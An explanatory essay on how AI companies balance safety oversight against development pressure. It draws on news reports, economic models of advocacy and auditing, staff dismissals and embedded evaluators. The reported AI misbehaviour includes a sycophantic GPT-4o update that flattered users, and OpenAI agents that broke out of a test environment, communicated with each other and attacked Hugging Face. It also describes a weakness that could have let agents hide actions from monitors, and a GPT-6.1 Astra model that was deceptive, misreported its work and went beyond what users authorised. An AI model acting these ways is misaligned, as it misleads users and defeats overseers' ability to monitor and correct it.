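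According to Jan Leike, a former employee, and a press report, OpenAI's Superalignment team got less computing power than it was promised, although some of the report's unnamed sources may have been Leike's colleagues. The promise was vague. OpenAI hadn't said whether the team would get an even share each year or most of it at the end, and a fifth of the computing power of mid-2023 would be only 2 per cent of the total once the company had ten times as much. Misaligned incentives would explain the shortfall, since developers wanted the same processors. Office politics may also explain part of it. Ilya Sutskever, the team's most senior backer, had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and the team may have lost resources when he lost influence.

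In September 2026, Anthropic published figures showing that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times.

Anthropic gave a second figure, 12 per cent, which news reports interpret differently. The Business Times reports it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agree. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a similar account, with 6 to 12 per cent going to "safety monitoring" depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of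 AI Research Compute in July* takes 12 per cent to be AI-driven research's share of all research computing, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. The first reading seems the most likely. If it is right, safety got less than 6 per cent of the computing power used for human-led research.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Suppose that out of 100 units, 80 went to pure capability work, 6 to safety and 14 to work that served both. Giving safety half the credit for the shared work would raise its share from 6 to 13 per cent. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, and some of it depends more on skilled people. The figures cover one week in July, which might not be typical. Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace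 of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

The share of computing power that goes to safety also depends on which total is used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a hypothetical company that spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research and 4 per cent on other research, such as safety. That 4 per cent is about 6 per cent of the computing power used for research. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose such breakdowns and that an independent auditor check them.

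*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Anthropic described computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. However, an auditor could confirm how many processors a job used more easily than what the job was for. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) expect companies under a limit on capability work to adjust or reframe what they do so that it falls outside the limit. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some safety work as capability work than the reverse. Anthropic's rule for shared work also leans toward counting it as capability work.

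### Why developers may mind a delay more

Developers can often give up some computing power more easily than they can accept a late launch. They run many experiments at once, and the least promising add little, so a company that loses 5 per cent of its processors loses less than 5 per cent of what it would have learned.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's progress over a 90-day cycle is proportional to its computing power raised to the power of 0.4. Giving up 5 per cent of the computing power would reduce progress by about 2 per cent, or about two days' worth. Giving up 20 per cent would reduce it by about 8.5 per cent, or nearly eight days' worth. A safety review that delays the launch by 14 days sets the company back further, and the company may also lose customers to a rival in that time.

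Overseers and developers could strike a bargain in which overseers get more processors and staff in return for rarely delaying a launch. Both groups might be better off than if they fought over everything, and the overseers could do a great deal of useful research. But the company could then point to a growing safety budget even if no safety finding ever delayed a release. The share of computing power given to oversight is therefore poor evidence of whether overseers can hold a model back, and this would be true of Anthropic's 6 per cent even if every press report agreed on what the figure meant.

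The superalignment team's experience suggests that even the easier concession can fail. Twenty per cent of computing power was a large promise, and developers may have come to see it as a threat to their own work.

### Less time for tests

Unnamed OpenAI staff told The Washington Post, in a story published in July 2024, that the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests to meet GPT-4o's launch date that May. They also said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that they had squeezed the tests into a single week, which was enough time to finish but not the best way to do it.

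In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to test models, when they had once had months. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. METR also wrote that it had relatively little time to test o3. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

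One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a particular flaw each day and take 60 days on average to find it. They would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it within six months but only an 11 per cent chance within a week. If automation made them ten times as fast, they would have a 69 per cent chance within a week. It would have to make them about 26 times as fast for a week of testing to match six months at the original speed.

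Automation could plausibly do this for routine tests, which a company can run on thousands of processors at once. It probably helps less when a tester needs time to get used to a model and notice something odd about it. Public reports don't break down the lost time by type of testing, so OpenAI's reply may explain much of the change or only a little of it. The 2024 report is stronger evidence about incentives because it describes tests that had to fit a launch date already set.

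Reports about other developers mostly concern what they published, which is weaker evidence of how long they tested, because a company can finish its tests on time and still publish the results late. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Until the model cards came out, people were using the models but outsiders couldn't check either company's results.

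In the newest example, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best released one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic had no plans to release it, so skipping them broke no rule. But a testing policy built around releases may give staff little reason to test an internal model as thoroughly as one meant for release.

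### Good numbers and uneasy testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update and what had gone wrong.

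OpenAI added a reward to ChatGPT's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

The review before release then produced conflicting evidence. Automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which the company compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with everyone else's. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style and hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured it.

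OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update despite testers' unease has a reasonable defence. Testers will feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that held them all back would make few improvements. OpenAI had already released several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. But staff could have delayed the launch for some days to find out what was bothering the testers and build a test for it.

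The account mentions no deadline or bonus, so we can't say that anyone approved the update for personal gain. It does describe the mechanism behind the multitask problem. OpenAI had a number for user approval but not for the testers' doubts, and it went with the number. The same bias had entered twice, since OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to judge it. The A/B test was therefore likely to miss the fault that the new reward had made more likely.

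OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it couldn't measure them well or A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some volunteers try new versions early. Under these rules, testers' concerns formally count in launch decisions, but someone senior still has to act on them when the numbers look good.

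### What staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report that this happened during routine tests of the models' hacking skills, for which it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart communicated with each other, and some 700 of them took part in the attack, according to figures from METR in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

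OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the models had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company let the evaluation continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff investigated and tightened controls, but the company still didn't understand the scale of the activity.

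OpenAI said that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but they imply different standards for staff who couldn't know what would happen in July.

The reports are much less informative about priorities and pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Readers can't learn from the report whether the team that noticed the problem in May asked anyone to stop the tests, who would have had to agree, or whether that person had a schedule to keep.

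Commercial pressure alone does not seem to explain the activity. Most of it came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the model had no launch date. The tests were also part of oversight. Evaluation staff wanted the models unrestrained so they could measure them accurately, while security and monitoring staff would normally want them restrained. The two groups of overseers therefore had conflicting goals, which can happen even when no developers are involved.

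OpenAI's reason for disabling the safeguards explains only part of what happened. Blocking a model's actions would have spoiled the measurement, but an alarm that only alerted staff could have left the result unchanged. According to the company's report, guardrails it used in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. So OpenAI had a suitable alarm, and it protected its customers' use of the models better than its own research.

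Incentives could explain that difference, since outsiders rarely see failures in internal systems and monitoring uses computing power that could go to research. OpenAI has since promised to devote more computing power to checking models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But no source reports that anyone asked for such monitoring before July and was refused. Staff may simply have trusted the isolated environment to work as designed.

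The company also plans to centralise its response to incidents, which suggests that different people held different pieces of the evidence. If so, the company could have put speed ahead of safety without anyone deciding to, because each person only had to treat one odd event as someone else's problem or as a nuisance to fix before carrying on. NASA's managers treated falling foam in much the same way.

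### Filters that nobody knew were off

Anthropic's worst disclosed lapse looks more like an accident. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they had some 133 million exchanges with the models.

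A setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records of suspicious exchanges, so nobody reviewing those records could have noticed that the filters were off. Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. Staff read the most worrying conversations that didn't come from deliberate safety exercises, and a sample of those that did, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also corrected its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

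Leaving the filters off on one platform appears to have been unintentional, since they were already running elsewhere and omitting them would have saved little compared with the embarrassment. Incentives may still help explain why the mistake lasted eleven months, because an employee who checks old safeguards will usually have no visible results to show for the work.

Anthropic concluded that it probably has other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about, which seems right. It said it published the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same gap.

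### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has also accepted delays to its own work. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, it paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

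A second pause followed in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents sometimes succeeded, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

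On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had itself decided when to stop training and when it was safe to resume.

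In both May and September, OpenAI staff learned that a model under development had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. The company continued its tests in May but stopped training its best models in September. It may have understood the danger better by then, and its newer models may have been more dangerous. But a widely publicized breach had also occurred between the two events, and another would have been far more embarrassing, so the risk of continuing was easier to see. Overseers evidently can win an argument for stopping, but it is harder when the risk they are warning about hasn't yet led to a publicized incident.

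On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

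OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a new model. Both gave OpenAI strong reasons to launch, so the decision is better evidence of effective oversight than it would have been in a quiet month. But OpenAI also faced pressure to be cautious. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

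The faults would also have annoyed paying customers, because a business that gives a model a long task wants an honest report of what the model did. Fixing them would therefore have helped both safety and sales to some extent, unlike in the GPT-4o case, where users liked the fault. The new model was also an improvement on earlier ones in that it was less inclined to do a job lazily. Persistence may make a model both more useful and more likely to overstep its instructions, which could partly explain Jain's trade-off.

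OpenAI planned to train the model further as a basis for later versions, so the developers lost a launch date but kept most of their work. A company should find it easier to hold back a release when it can reuse the model this way, and other developers could do the same.

### Mistakes, motives and missing cases

To count as evidence of misaligned incentives, a case should show that someone knew of a concern, had a reason to prefer speed, and overrode the concern. The GPT-4o update comes closest, because OpenAI itself says that it knew of the testers' concerns and went ahead because users liked the update. The hurried tests of 2024 also fit, if the unnamed staff described them accurately. The superalignment team's missing processors fit fairly well, although the struggle over OpenAI's leadership could also explain them. Anthropic's filters don't fit, since nobody seems to have known of a concern.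 The Hugging Face breach fits only partly, because staff knew in May that something was wrong, but OpenAI hasn't explained why the tests went on.

Nearly every mistake described above weakened oversight. Ordinary mistakes would probably go in both directions, with some companies testing too long or holding back harmless models, so the pattern looks like evidence of a common motive. But it is partly a result of which mistakes become public. A company that shelves a harmless model after a false alarm may never learn that the alarm was false, and journalists are unlikely to hear of it.

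The public record of disputes between developers and overseers could be badly misleading. Suppose a company's overseers win 80 of 100 disputes in a year. If a quarter of their defeats become public, because something goes wrong or somebody resigns, but only one in 40 of their victories does, the public will hear of five defeats and two victories, and the overseers will seem to lose most of the time. If the company instead publicises a quarter of their victories and hides nearly all their defeats, they will seem to win almost always.

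Companies choose what to disclose. The Business Times reported that OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September 2026 and promised to continue. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These counts measure different things, but they suggest that the public has seen detailed accounts of only some incidents.

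Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare a draft of its August risk report with internal messages and documents, and published the resulting criticism. The review objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended. Outsiders learned only from the review that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the official risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low". They chose the higher rating, even though Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one.

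A company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that doesn't. ITPro notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents involving their own models only after OpenAI had disclosed its breach, so their earlier silence was weak evidence that they had had no incidents. Google DeepMind and xAI appear here mainly for publishing test results late. This may be because their overseers win more disputes than OpenAI's do, or because fewer people there talk to the press.

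## Should overseers be separate from developers, and what keeps them independent?

Overseers who keep losing disputes with developers might do better with their own managers, careers and rewards. Economists have worked out when it is worth paying two groups to argue over each release, which seems wasteful if one fair-minded person could study both sides. They have also studied whether overseers stay honest when the people they check can hire and fire them.

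### Paying two people to disagree

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a fair-minded investigator can be expensive to motivate. In its model, there may be evidence for either or both of two causes, and someone has to search for it. The decision maker can't see how hard anyone searched, so pay depends only on the final decision. If the search finds evidence for only one cause, that cause wins. If it finds evidence for both or neither, the decision maker chooses a compromise.

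Suppose an AI company can release a model to everyone, hold it back, or compromise with a limited trial. Its staff can search for evidence that the model is ready and for evidence that it is dangerous. Each search takes one unit of effort and has a 30 per cent chance of success.

A single investigator needs a bonus for reaching a definite result, because an indefinite one leads the company to choose a limited trial, which it would also choose if the investigator had done nothing. One search has a 30 per cent chance of producing a definite result, but two have only a 42 per cent chance, because evidence on one side cancels evidence on the other. The second search adds just 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 8.33 to make it worthwhile. At that bonus, the company pays 3.5 on average for work that costs 2. If each search had a 50 per cent chance of success, the second would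 add nothing, and no bonus would be large enough.

Suppose the company hires two advocates and pays one for a release and the other for a hold. Each has a 21 per cent chance of winning, by finding evidence when the other doesn't. A bonus of 4.76 is enough to make both search, and the company pays only 2 in total on average.

Advocates hide whatever hurts their side, but a single investigator has a reason to hide things too. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides can earn the bonus by suppressing half of it. With two advocates, each may find what the other hid. Kamenica, an economist at the University of Chicago, describes earlier work concluding that all the evidence comes out if it can be checked and there is always somebody who wants the truth known, whatever it is. A failed test is easier to check than a tester's vague unease.

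*Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans, who care about the outcome themselves, cost less to hire than impartial agents, even when a company can pay for good evidence as well as for decisions. This is a reason to hire overseers who already worry about safety. But the saving disappears if they lack the time or access to search properly, because then nobody finds what the developers left out.

### A judge who has already decided

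Advocacy also works only if the arbiter follows the evidence. If the executive in the example wants to launch, and so releases the model whenever the evidence is balanced or missing, developers win 70 per cent of the time without doing any work. Searching would raise this to 79 per cent, but at a bonus of 4.76 the extra 9 points are worth only 0.43, so they stop searching for evidence.

Overseers still search because they have a 30 per cent chance of the bonus. But if the executive also ignores half of their findings, that chance falls to 15 per cent, which is worth 0.71, and they stop searching too. The executive then receives no evidence of danger and may conclude that there was no danger.

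A bonus of about 6.67 would get the overseers searching again, but the executive who favours a launch may also set the bonus. Real overseers often keep looking because they care, although some will eventually resign. Separating overseers from developers probably achieves little if someone already committed to launching still makes the decision.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how one executive can have conflicting duties. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR, the outside evaluator, should see. According to the company, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep its intellectual property from outsiders. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would see too little. Both concerns were reasonable, but someone responsible for both research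 and safety has to weigh one duty against the other.

### When dissent helps the leader

Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar studied a different benefit of disagreement in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009). In their model, a leader with private information chooses a project and someone else carries it out. Both have favourite projects, and the person doing the work tries harder when success seems likely.

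A chief executive of an AI company has a reason to follow the evidence about a model if the staff who must secure and monitor it prefer caution, because they will put their full effort into a launch only when they believe the evidence supports it. If everyone at the company is eager to launch, she can ignore a worrying test and her staff will still work hard. Cautious staff know that she has this reason to follow the evidence, so they can infer something about what she has seen from her decision to launch.

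Giving cautious staff a role in a launch has a drawback, because they may work less hard even when the launch is safe. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar find that dissent is most useful when uncertainty is high and the leader's information matters a lot, conditions that seem to apply to frontier AI. But the dissenters they study help carry out the project. An overseer who writes a report and has no role in the launch cannot withhold effort from it, so the leader loses less by ignoring them.

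### The case for joint teams

Developers know things about a model that no report contains, such as which training data they added in a hurry. An overseer who works beside them is more likely to hear about these things while problems are still quick to fix. Suppose a flaw takes one day to fix early in training and 30 days just before launch. If a separate team finds ten flaws just before launch, fixing them takes 300 days of work. If a joint team finds five of them early and the other five just before launch, the total is 155 days. Early fixes also give the two sides less to fight about, because a one-day fix rarely threatens a launch date.

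Outside evaluators have made a similar argument for working closer to development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn about those by testing the model alone. Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound.

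Overseers risk coming to share their colleagues' hopes. Some psychologists have suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that were true regardless of incentives, joint teams and embedded evaluators would both be poor choices. The best evidence that incentives can overcome the problem comes from factories in western India.

### Who pays the pollution auditor?

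Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, a plant had to change auditors after three years, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors evidently didn't take them.

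Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For half of them, chosen at random, it made four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
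- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these visits confirmed their readings.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported readings below the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because very low ones would have attracted attention. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 per cent less likely.

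Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly for the plants that weren't paying them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is encouraging because it suggests that checkers who get close to a client won't always take its side.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

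Duflo and colleagues chose the plants at random, so their experiment is much stronger evidence than any comparison of AI companies. But they introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell whether assigning auditors at random mattered more than the repeat visits. They have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. It also matters that a second team could measure the same chimney. No instrument can settle whether a model would deceive its makers, so two honest evaluators may disagree about it.

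An overseer whose manager wants to launch is in much the same position as the old auditors. AI companies could copy the new system by having a public body assign evaluators, paying them from a common fund, and having a second evaluator repeat some of their work. The results would also have to reach someone who could punish the company for bad ones, as they did in Gujarat.

### Giving overseers some protection

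An overseer's independence within a company depends first on whom they report to. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives have had the final say. Google DeepMind has relied on internal councils, including one led by its co-founder Shane Legg. In each case, most overseers report to people who also want the company's models to succeed. Direct access to the board would let a worried overseer bypass those people, but part-time directors might struggle to follow the technical argument.

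A company also has to decide whether its overseers can veto a release or only advise on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, but the board's Safety and Security Committee has been able to delay a release since 2024. At Anthropic, the dedicated safety officer has shared the final decision with the chief executive. Google DeepMind's councils review the evidence and approve safeguards, but their members include executives.

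A permanent veto for overseers has a drawback, since in the earlier example it would lower the company's threshold from 0.10 to the overseers' 0.02. A temporary veto would cost less. In that example, a hold long enough to run the further test is worthwhile if the delay and the test together cost less than the $6.3 million the test is worth. The board could decide after the hold.

Overseers also need a budget that their opponents can't cut, which NASA's safety staff lacked. OpenAI promised its superalignment team something similar but reportedly didn't deliver it. Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent only measures past use and doesn't entitle overseers to that share. Google DeepMind has not published a comparable breakdown.

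Protection from dismissal is probably the weakest point. American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a law forbids it. By contrast, international guidelines for bank supervisors call for a bank's board to approve the removal of a chief risk officer, and for the bank to disclose the removal and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on models and safeguards, and don't give ordinary safety researchers similar protection. A company could give a few senior overseers this protection without making every employee impossible to dismiss.

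The last protection is a right to speak to outsiders. In 2024, OpenAI dropped exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. Anthropic promised the same year not to use such agreements in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns. It now also tells employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories. The White House accord that Google signed in September 2026 commits it to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, but this falls short of giving its staff a right to speak to one.

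### A third line of defence

Large companies in other industries often divide risk management into "three lines of defence". In an AI company, the first line would be the research and product teams, which are responsible for the risks they create. The second would be the risk and safety specialists who advise and challenge those teams. The third would be internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines work and reports to the board instead of the chief executive.

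Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI companies should have internal auditors. The auditors could find safety practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risk. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, who may not want to bring a complaint to the manager it concerns.

An internal auditor's job is often to check that a documented safeguard is actually in place, which doesn't require being better than other staff at predicting what a model will do. An auditor who tried a forbidden question on each of Anthropic's platforms would have had a good chance of noticing that the biological weapons filters were off for contractors.

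Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on its auditors' ability to recognise a bad practice. He also acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that it reduces serious risks. He argues that AI companies should at least copy what is already standard practice elsewhere, which seems fair because an audit team is cheap compared with a training run.

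### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had publicly called for more caution. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that overseers could still monitor it.

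The Wall Street Journal traces the dismissals to a leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began an investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected the researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse records of the breach. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear.

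OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also claimed to have found a "pattern of misconduct", The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports, but gave no public details. A spokeswoman said that staff weren't allowed to use Signal for this, but that it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

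The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first. In a post quoted by Associated Press (2026), he said he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

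Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Nobody outside the investigation can establish which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that any of the three leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. There is also no public evidence that their views on safety influenced the decision. The choice of these three tells us little about the motive, because people who work on hidden reasoning and talk to outsiders would be natural suspects in an honest investigation of this leak and also natural targets if OpenAI wanted an excuse.

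Some commentators have been quicker to judge. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed. These cases make suspicion reasonable, but a company with valuable secrets and many outspoken staff could have two real leaks in two years.

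The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on OpenAI's true reasons. Suppose an employee has $3 million in unvested equity and thinks a conversation with an evaluator carries a 1 per cent chance of dismissal. The conversation then costs the employee $30,000 on average and brings no personal gain. If OpenAI had explained which rule the researchers broke, employees who followed it could have estimated their own risk as close to zero. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns.

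The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep models' reasoning readable and say clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and suggests that the clarity of the new rules for staff will be an early test of whether it did.

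### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Before the dismissals, AI companies had begun to promise outsiders access closer to an employee's. Anthropic committed first, and on 12 September Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Earlier reviews had been much more limited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies, and each company approved what the report could disclose about it. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site and left much of its analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand.

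In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what Anthropic removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

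OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. The table shows the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator | Company | What it does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Broad risk assessments by six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
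| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people look for signs that models subvert control, over four months | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Reviews internal alignment tests on site for six weeks | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
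| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyses models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI gives its evaluators a good deal of useful material, including source code, training data and unreleased models. Apollo Research can explain in public how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. A report with disclosed gaps is much less likely to mislead people than one whose worst findings were removed without notice.

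Critics focused on evaluators' access to OpenAI's staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

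Limiting interviews to a list approved by the company can keep evaluators from learning about a problem. Suppose five of 500 employees know about a serious problem, and the company approves 20 people for interviews. If it chose them at random, the chance that the list included any of the five would be about 19 per cent. If any employee could approach the evaluators privately, only one of the five would have to be willing to talk. After the October dismissals, an employee might well hesitate to talk if the company would find out.

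OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. They can also ask OpenAI to confirm in writing what they learned informally, and Apollo Research can report a refusal. Its protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Starting with a restricted pilot is sensible if the restrictions later loosen.

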